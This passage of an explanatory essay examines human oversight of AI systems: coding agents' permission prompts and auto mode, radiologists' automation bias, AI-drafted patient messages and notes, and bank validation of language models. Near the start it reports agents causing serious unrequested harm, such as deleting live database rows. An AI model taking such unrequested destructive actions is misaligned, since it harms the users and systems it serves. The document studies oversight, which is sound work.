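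Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be working on riskier systems. The rate of serious harm in ordinary sessions could also be far lower, since these percentages cover only flagged sessions.

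Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, has reached the same conclusion about prompts. Gomes and McPeak write in *Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, and they give this as a reason for Cursor's automatic reviewer. Both Cursor and Anthropic sell agents that are more useful when they don't have to stop and wait, so their arguments call for some caution, though that doesn't make the observation wrong. Even Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

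### From approving to interrupting

Users can supervise an agent without approving each step, by watching it and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that Claude Code users move toward this approach as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let every action run automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions.

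Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in strategy. Beginners tend to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. This is plausible, so a rise in automatic approval does not necessarily mean less oversight. The Decoder was less impressed and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still let 91 percent of turns run without interrupting.

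Automatic approval may produce some of the extra interruptions. An agent that doesn't stop for permission can do more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. A user who still gets prompts can correct the agent by refusing one, and so has less need to interrupt. The experienced users are also a selected group, because people who found they couldn't trust the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

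Interrupting an agent works better when its actions can be undone. A user can stop an agent that starts rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but an agent may finish sending an email or deleting a database before the user has read about it. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds, so the interruption rate doesn't show what share of dangerous actions they stop.

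Supervision at this higher level also relies on people having their own view of where the work should go. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they keep one. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor at points that called for judgment, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it about half the time.

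Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily an error. But many of these analysts would apparently have decided differently if the agent had favored a different answer. The users who reject 39 percent of plans seem less likely to defer to the agent, perhaps because they chose the task and already know what they want from it. When users don't know what they want, their review of the agent's plan may add less independent judgment than it appears to.

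### More output than anyone can read

Removing prompts tends to send more work to the people who review pull requests. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though keen users may have been more productive anyway. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

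The October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff by Wilmers and colleagues gives the fullest account of how this affects a workplace. By August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, adds that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research organization and that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved code changes) as in December 2025.

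Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
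| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Hochstein, who writes about software and its failures, points out that a week has only 168 hours. The estimate of 424 hours assumes that a token is three quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute, which puts the output at about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading at this speed would get through about 9 percent of it. Nobody needs to read it all, since much of it is presumably commands, working notes and drafts that the agent later replaced. But code takes longer to understand than prose, and the estimate leaves out agents that run in the background.

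Employees therefore have to choose what to look at, and the agents give them little help. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who report an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with the same urgency. Permission prompts have the same fault when harmless and disastrous commands appear in the same kind of box.

Employees have responded partly with more automation, building agents that sort other agents' requests or having one agent review another's output. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic offers a glimpse of an AI-first workplace*, reports that it rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Some news reports have wrongly described this as a share of working time. An automatic classifier produced the figures by sorting a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries according to whether they concerned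 managing agents or the work itself. The category includes writing instructions and building dashboards as well as checking results, so it doesn't measure how much checking people do.

One comparison in the study bears on whether bad code gets through. According to the Korean summary, Wilmers and colleagues compared agents' code with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and directory. They measured how much of the code people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they explicitly reversed the change. Agents' code and human code did not differ in how often people deleted or reversed it.

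This result is encouraging, and it partly provides the measure of quality that Yu and colleagues lacked. It would be hard to explain if agents were adding many obvious faults and nobody was stopping them. But engineers may give agents the easier jobs within a directory, and a security hole can go unnoticed for longer than 90 days. Review could also have weakened without changing the rate, if agents make fewer errors to begin with. With five times as many commits, an unchanged rate means about five times as many faulty changes to find and reverse.

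Outsiders have been unable to check these figures because Anthropic published charts and totals without the underlying data. The company also tripled in size within a year, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of rapid growth. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays doubts that researchers expressed to the Guardian about the motives behind the report and its framing, when the company was expected to list on the stock market. Investors might well like to hear that its agents already work more hours than its staff. The figures may still be accurate, but Anthropic had more reason to publish the comparison with human code than it would have had if the agents' code had looked worse.

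In Claude sessions at Anthropic, agents spend about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein raises a different objection, that they never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent is a loss to the company only if it had useful work to do next. Engineers may spend some of the waiting time reading what the agent has done, and a manager who sees it only as delay could easily shorten it by having them read less.

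## Reading each case: clinicians and AI findings, messages and notes

Engineers can leave most of an agent's output unread, but hospitals expect a doctor to look at every scan and sign every note. Doctors also have more practice than most professionals at checking automated findings one case at a time. In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and researchers have since compared hundreds of thousands of readings made with and without it.

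In radiology, the radiologist and the software check each other. A programmer reviews code that an agent wrote, whereas a radiologist usually reads the image first and then looks at what the software found. The software may catch something the radiologist missed, and the radiologist has to reject the software's errors. This can fail if the radiologist accepts a wrong finding or ignores a correct one.

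### Why marks on mammograms didn't help

The early software, known as computer-aided detection, marks areas of concern, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs further tests. It is a fixed program, so the same version puts the same marks on the same digital image. Radiologists can get used to its tendencies, such as marking harmless scars.

Early tests on selected images looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found between two screenings. The radiologists flagged 42 percent of the cancers with the detection software and 32 percent without it. They also flagged more of the healthy women with the software, 24 percent compared with 17 percent, and the software marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases.

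In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection software for fewer than 5 percent of US screening mammograms. The government's health insurance programs began paying more for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of screening mammograms in Medicare, the program for older people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. All came from ordinary US practice between 2003 and 2009, and cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

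Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly cleared 91.6 percent of healthy cases with it and 91.4 percent without it. Either way, they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings. With the software they found 1.2 cases per 1,000 of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, compared with 0.9 without it, but they found no more invasive cancers. Lehman and colleagues repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year using the software, in case people needed time to learn it, and the results stayed the same.

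Of the radiologists, 107 read mammograms both with and without the software. They caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. This suggests that the software's marks did harm, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it is a subgroup result. These radiologists typically read only about 7 percent of their mammograms without the software, and those may have come from unusual clinics or patients.

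Lehman and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit partly to the number of false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would help find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At ten seconds per mark, a radiologist would spend five and a half to eleven hours on them for each extra cancer found. Radiologists who dismissed every mark at a glance would nearly always be right, but they would probably dismiss the useful one too.

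A missing mark can also mislead readers. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent eye-tracking study in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at these cases less.

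Lehman and colleagues report that the software cost more than $400 million a year. Few people in a clinic had a reason to drop it, because insurers paid for it and an individual radiologist couldn't see that it made no difference. That became clear only from registry data on more than 3,000 cancers.

### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists would follow an AI when it was wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast images, which range from normal to highly suspicious. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

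| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI was right and a large difference when it was wrong. But even the very experienced group gave the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. That group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

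The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer. "Negative" and "benign", for example, are different categories, but both mean the woman needs no further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the results can't carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated and had such a high error rate.

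It is hard to tell whether real errors would be easier or harder to catch. In the clinic, radiologists know that a patient's health depends on the answer, which should make them more careful. But these radiologists mostly followed a tool whose suggestions were wrong 30 percent of the time, and a tool that was wrong 1 percent of the time would give them much less reason for doubt. RSNA also reports that average reading time per image fell over the session, which practice could explain just as well as declining care.

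Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63 percent of the time without the AI and only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers did so 63 percent of the time in both conditions. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's mistakes.

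AI can also make readers less suspicious, which is partly useful. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand's *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. With AI they caught 75 percent of the cancers instead of 81 percent, but correctly cleared 86 percent of the healthy women instead of 67 percent. A hospital would have to decide how many unnecessary recalls it would accept to avoid missing one cancer before it could judge whether the results with AI were better or worse.

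### Three departments in one hospital

Radiologists in experiments followed wrong suggestions, but some radiologists in a real hospital ignored the AI. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months. The chest, breast and pediatric departments each had an AI tool. In all three, radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, which came with no explanation and usually differed from theirs.

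| | Chest | Breast | Pediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find lung nodules and judge whether they are dangerous | Find abnormal tissue and judge whether it is dangerous | Estimate how mature a child's bones are |
| What radiologists could re-examine | Detailed CT scans with adjustable views and contrast, and earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of a hand and a textbook of standard images |
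| When the tool disagreed | They examined the area again and often changed their judgment | They usually dismissed the result after a brief look | They looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their judgment |

Only the chest radiologists regularly worked the AI's results into their diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to "AI interrogation practices". When the tool marked a spot, chest radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In one case the tool marked three possible nodules that a radiologist hadn't flagged. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his report.

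This kind of questioning doesn't require an explanation from the software. The chest radiologists could find out whether a marked spot was a nodule, even though they never found out why the tool had marked it.

The breast radiologists were just as conscientious but had less time, each evaluating more than 100 patients on a typical day at less than three minutes per case. Years of checking marks that turned out to be harmless had convinced them the tool was, in one radiologist's words, "just another step for me to do". This is very close to what Lehman and colleagues' arithmetic would predict, even though the tool was newer and used neural networks.

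The makers of the pediatric department's tool had published results showing that it agreed with radiologists in over 95 percent of cases, but the hospital's radiologists found that it disagreed with them most of the time. Both can be true because the published figure covered only whether a child's bone age was normal or abnormal. The radiologists worked in whole years, while the tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". The radiologists couldn't check the extra eight months because they had only the same X-ray to look at again. The tool's underlying algorithm could map the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to its answer, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

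Copying the chest department's habit might not have been enough for the other two departments. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to question a tool when it reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other rich evidence to examine. The chest department had better evidence than the pediatric one and apparently more time than the breast one. The study also didn't measure accuracy, so the chest radiologists may have accepted some wrong marks, and the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks they saw.

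These radiologists may have been less easily led than the ones in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment partly because, at the hospital, they had to commit to a view before seeing the AI's. They also had long experience with their tools, while the radiologists in the experiment had seen only ten suggestions, all correct, before the errors began.

The chest department is one of the few places where close checking seems to have lasted. The hospital had bought the tool several years before the study. One radiologist who couldn't load its results for a scan messaged a technician, then telephoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She said the tool picked up something real every now and then, which made her want to go back to it. By the earlier calculation, checking was still useful often enough to be worth the effort. But nobody had measured how carefully the department checked in its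 first year, so its checking may once have been even closer.

### Replies to patients

The radiologists also had the advantage of a stable tool. In the United States, an approved medical AI system can't keep learning while hospitals use it, and a new version needs further approval, so the tools Lebovitz and colleagues observed didn't change during the study. A language model that drafts replies to patients may warn about a drug interaction in one draft and omit the warning from the next, even if two patients ask the same question. The doctor also has to notice that something is missing, and nothing in the draft marks the omission.

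In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in such drafts. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts without editing them, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. That is a catch rate of 25 to 35 percent. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, and that some of the errors had serious implications for safety.

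Of the 20 physicians, 7 to 9 sent a given draft untouched and 13 to 15 sent it with the error still in it, so between 4 and 8 changed something but left the mistake. A manager who used edits to measure checking would have counted those drafts as reviewed. The physicians' own impressions were no better a guide, since 75 percent of them considered the drafts safe.

This was a simulation with invented patients, and more than one draft in five contained a planted error. In real use, clinicians discard most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 healthcare professionals in New York City, who used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. Improving the instructions to the model raised use from 12 to 20 percent. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent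 that nobody answered, so clinicians had a lot of text to skip.

Discarding a draft is an easy and effective way to stop an error. Low use could mean that clinicians are choosy and the drafts they do send are mostly good, or that they find the drafts useless for reasons unrelated to errors, such as length. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts in trials with real patients were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and nearly always needed editing. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context. None of these findings shows how often clinicians catch errors in the drafts they send. If better models make most drafts good enough to use, clinicians will discard fewer of them.

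### Notes that write themselves

Many doctors now also use software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. Checking the note should be easier than checking a reply that depends on an old file, because the doctor was in the room. But the doctor has to remember the visit, and may sign the note hours later, after seeing a dozen other patients.

Several studies have measured how much doctors change these drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. They left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed about a third of the words, and family doctors about 8 percent. The software's vendor supplied these measurements for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so the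 amount of editing may differ in the rest.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians working with 248 AI-written notes added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Across all the notes, they deleted about 5 percent of the software's text. The software may have rarely written anything false and mainly left things out. Or clinicians may remember what they meant to include and add it, but not read closely enough to spot a sentence that shouldn't be there. Finding out would require comparing the notes with recordings of the visits.

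Clinicians also edit for reasons that have little to do with errors. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that besides correcting mistakes and restoring missing details, clinicians rewrote text to fit their specialty's norms and to meet billing and legal requirements. Some used the software only for sections they considered reliable. Heavy editing may therefore reflect careful checking or a specialist's strong views about style.

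The largest of these studies is somewhat reassuring about the effort clinicians put into revising AI drafts. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, examined 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in AI-assisted notes, but those who wrote both kinds spent about as long revising the AI's drafts as revising their own.

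It also replaced a flawed practice. About 18 percent of the conventional notes contained text copied from earlier records, compared with 9 percent of the AI-assisted ones. Copied text can carry an outdated fact from visit to visit, and doctors had been signing it long before language models were available. But Kashiouris and colleagues didn't check whether the AI-assisted notes were accurate, so their study doesn't show which kind contained more errors.

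Little is known about whether doctors check these notes less carefully after several months. Studies that follow the same clinicians' editing from month to month appear to be very rare, and the studies above give a single figure for the whole period. Kashiouris and colleagues followed clinicians for about a year after the software was introduced, but they tracked how often people used it. By early 2026, about half of the clinicians were active users, and 77 percent of those used it for more than 40 percent of their notes. Heavier use means more drafts to check, but these figures don't measure how well clinicians check them.

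A hospital with dated drafts and signed notes could plot each clinician's edits against the number of AI notes they had already signed to see whether their editing changed. As with the pull requests, a decline could also mean that the software had improved, so the hospital would need to count the errors left in the signed notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that even one-off comparisons between real drafts and final notes are scarce.

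### One reader or two

In the cases so far, hospitals mostly kept their routine and gave the doctor something extra to look at, but a Swedish breast screening trial changed the routine. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In one group of the trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The other group had the usual two readers and no AI.

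*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that interim results had already shown 44 percent less reading work for radiologists. If each scan was read either once or twice, that reduction means about 12 percent of scans got a second reader, since 1.12 readings per scan is 44 percent less than 2.

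The percentages count a cancer as missed if it appeared between screenings or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 82 of these interval cancers, 12 percent fewer than the other group's 93. The true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so AusDoc's headline is wrong to present this as a proven reduction. The trial did establish that the AI group was not worse by more than the 20 percent margin the researchers had set.

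Most of the improvement in the detection rate therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Going by the published figures, screening found about 338 in the AI group and 262 in the other. Finding 76 more cancers at screening reduced the number that appeared later by only 11, so many of the extra ones would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a woman's life, but some such cancers would never have caused harm. The gain was at least in detecting invasive cancers, where computer-aided detection had made no difference.

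A mark on an image helps only if the radiologist pays attention to it, but a risk score that brings in a second radiologist has an effect whether or not the first one believes it. The score also directs attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the 120 highest-scoring scans contain 80 percent of the cases. About one in 19 of those scans then shows cancer, compared with one in 550 of the rest. Two radiologists read the high-scoring scans, and the time saved comes from the others.

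The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from this reallocation, because the AI group's radiologists also saw the AI's marks. The software was also much newer than the kind Lehman and colleagues studied. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, separated the two contributions by using AI as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This also did better than conventional reading, and again the AI could have an effect without anyone noticing a mark. It saved no initial readings, though, since both radiologists still read every scan.

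The screening program changed its routine openly and compared the result with the old one, so giving most scans one reader isn't oversight erosion. Oversight could still erode within the new routine. The single reader of a low-scoring scan knows that the AI rated it low risk and will very rarely find a cancer in such scans. People tend to miss rare targets under these conditions, and there is no longer a second radiologist to catch what the first one overlooks.

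The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Its long follow-up tracks what happened to those women, so it doesn't show how the radiologists read scans in later years. After five years of finding almost nothing in low-scoring scans, radiologists may read them more quickly. They may also lose some of their ability to read scans without AI, as researchers have reported for doctors who perform colonoscopies with it. New mammography machines or software versions could also change what a score of 9 means, and only one radiologist reads a scan with that score, even if it contains a cancer.

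Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method. A region that adopts it for everyone no longer has a comparison group with two human readers, and interval cancers can take two years to appear. If radiologists began to miss more cancers among the low-scoring scans in 2027, the region would not see the full effect on that year's patients until the end of 2029.

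## Testing the system before use: model validation in banks

A hospital can ask a radiologist to look at every mammogram, but a bank that scores thousands of loan applications a day can't have someone recheck every score. Banks therefore test a scoring model before they use it and then rely on most of its results without examining them. The model is usually a statistical formula that estimates, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. The same application always gets the same score, so the test results hold until someone changes the formula or different kinds of people start to apply. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a bank learns less from testing it before use.

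### Effective challenge

The US version of this routine goes back to *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7. The agencies wanted banks to guard against losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. Their earlier publications had concentrated on validation, which means testing whether a model works as intended. SR 11-7 also covered how banks develop, use and govern their models.

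The guiding idea of model validation is "effective challenge", meaning that informed and objective people examine a model critically and get its faults corrected. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says these people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes. A colleague of the developers may understand the model perfectly but lack independence because they want the same launch bonus. A junior validator may be both expert and independent but lack the standing to stop the head of lending from ignoring their report.

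Many reviewers in earlier sections would fail this test. A developer who gives an agent a task and then approves its pull request isn't independent of the work. The loan officers at the German bank, who had to explain decisions they couldn't override, had no influence over the system.

### What the US rules cover now

SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but banks and their service providers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it with a looser version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version counts only "complex" quantitative methods as models and leaves out spreadsheet arithmetic and software that simply follows fixed rules. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor model management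 leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the main US guidance on testing models, currently covers predictable formulas but not systems that vary from run to run. A footnote excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The agencies plan to request information about how banks use them.

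Bank examiners are asking about these systems anyway. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have published the questions, documents and risk tiers their examiners may use. In November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC wrote the framework with AI assistance and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

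The OCC's supervisory framework suggests that controls should depend on what could happen if a system fails, not on how sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible, but the framework mostly lists things a bank "may" or "could" do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Banks still have a reason to follow it, since it indicates what examiners will ask.

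CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note, describes countries' approaches as increasingly divergent. For example, Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, finalized guideline E-23 in September 2025, which explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. When the guideline takes effect in May 2027, a Canadian bank will have to bring a language model into the same framework as the formula it uses to predict loan defaults, while a US bank can treat the language model separately.

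### From inventory to validation

Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to use a language model that summarizes loan applications. Under either country's approach, it isn't obvious how to put the model through the traditional validation steps.

The bank would begin with its inventory, a list of the models in use or under development with enough information to understand each one's risks. A default formula has one use, so it needs only one entry. The language model could also draft rejection letters or answer questions about tax law, and an entry that only names the product doesn't show whether anyone uses it for those tasks, so the bank needs an entry for each use. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests documenting what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must step in. The inventory will still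 miss uses that employees don't disclose, such as those of the legal assistant who wouldn't share his prompts.

Documentation should let someone other than the developers understand the model. For a formula that predicts loan defaults, it covers the data, the assumptions and the reasons for choosing them. A bank that rents a language model usually can't describe its training data or inner workings, because the supplier keeps them secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies recognized this problem with conventional vendor products too, but still expect banks to learn what they can about a product's design and performance. The bank can at least document the instructions and settings it uses, the model version and the test results.

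The bank then validates the model, ideally using people who didn't build it. They check whether its design makes sense and compare its outputs with what happened. If the formula gives 1,000 borrowers each a 3 percent chance of default, about 30 of them should default. Validators can also rebuild the formula from its documentation and run it on the same data. Any difference in the results points to a mistake in the original formula, the documentation or the rebuilt version.

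A language model can produce a different summary each time it runs, so validators have to judge the substance of each summary instead of checking that they can reproduce it. They also have to decide what counts as an error, for example when a summary gives the right income but omits a lawsuit, or mentions the lawsuit but gets the date wrong.

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose validators read summaries of 1,000 past applications and find a serious error in 20, or 2 percent. If 50 of the applicants were self-employed and 5 of the errors were in their summaries, the error rate was 10 percent for the self-employed and 1.6 percent for everyone else. With only 50 cases, the true rate for the self-employed could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent. The bank might reasonably approve the system for salaried applicants only.

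### Output drift in financial tasks

Some researchers would rather make AI output repeatable again. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested how consistently five models produce the same output on financial tasks. The models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, wrote client summaries with a required disclaimer, and turned plain-English requests into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The researchers also fixed the random seed and the order in which the software retrieved passages from the reports. They counted outputs as identical only if every character matched.

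| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

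At temperature 0.2, four of the five models also wrote identical database queries every time, although their answers about the annual reports had begun to vary. A bank therefore can't assume that consistency measured on one task holds for another.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the largest models are inconsistent because of their architecture, and recommend models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for regulated work. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment contradicts this explanation, because its engineers got an even larger model to give identical answers by changing only the software that ran it. GPT-OSS-120B's poor score may also come from how the provider ran it.

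The study compares providers by running Qwen on a local machine and Granite on IBM's cloud, so it doesn't show whether the same model gives the same output with two providers. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite. Sixteen runs is also a small sample. By the study's confidence intervals, a model with a perfect score might be consistent only 81 percent of the time.

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. They still label GPT-OSS-120B "non-compliant" on the grounds that regulators demand identical outputs. Yet two of its answers could differ by only a comma. The US agencies' 2026 guidance contains no such demand, and the OCC's framework suggests adapting validation to nondeterminism. For an audit, the bank can keep the summary that the loan officer read, whichever model wrote it.

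### Limits, monitoring and changes

After validation, the bank sets limits on how people may use the model. For a formula that predicts loan defaults, software can enforce many of these limits, for example by accepting only mortgage applications. A language model accepts almost any text, so an officer can paste in a business plan and get a confident assessment of a kind that nobody has tested. The bank can more easily restrict the model's access to tools. If the summarizing system has no connection to the payment system, it can't send money, whatever it outputs.

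Monitoring should then show whether the model still works. With a default formula, the bank eventually learns how good its estimates were because it sees which borrowers repay. It learns about wrong summaries only if somebody rereads them. Suppose a validator rereads 100 summaries a month and raises an alarm on finding five or more with serious errors. If the error rate stays at 2 percent, the validator will raise a false alarm about one month in twenty. If the rate doubles to 4 percent, the validator has only a 37 percent chance of raising the alarm in a given month. Morrison Foerster's summary says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A monthly sample of 100 would nearly always miss an event that happens once in 10,000 summaries.

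Finally, someone has to approve changes to the model. A bank decides when to change its own formula and can test the new version first. If it rents a language model, the supplier may decide. The agencies expect banks to validate a model before first using it but allow exceptions, such as when the business need is urgent. In those cases, they advise telling people about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A supplier's update can leave a bank using a model it hasn't validated even when there is no urgent need, and if the update is unannounced, the bank can't warn anyone. The agencies are also revising their guidance on suppliers and proposed a new version in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

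A bank can regularly rerun a fixed set of test applications, but this won't catch every fault. Khatchadourian and Franco cite one that Anthropic reported in September 2025, which caused random anomalies in Claude's output only at certain batch sizes. A bank that ran its tests when server traffic was low might have found nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital

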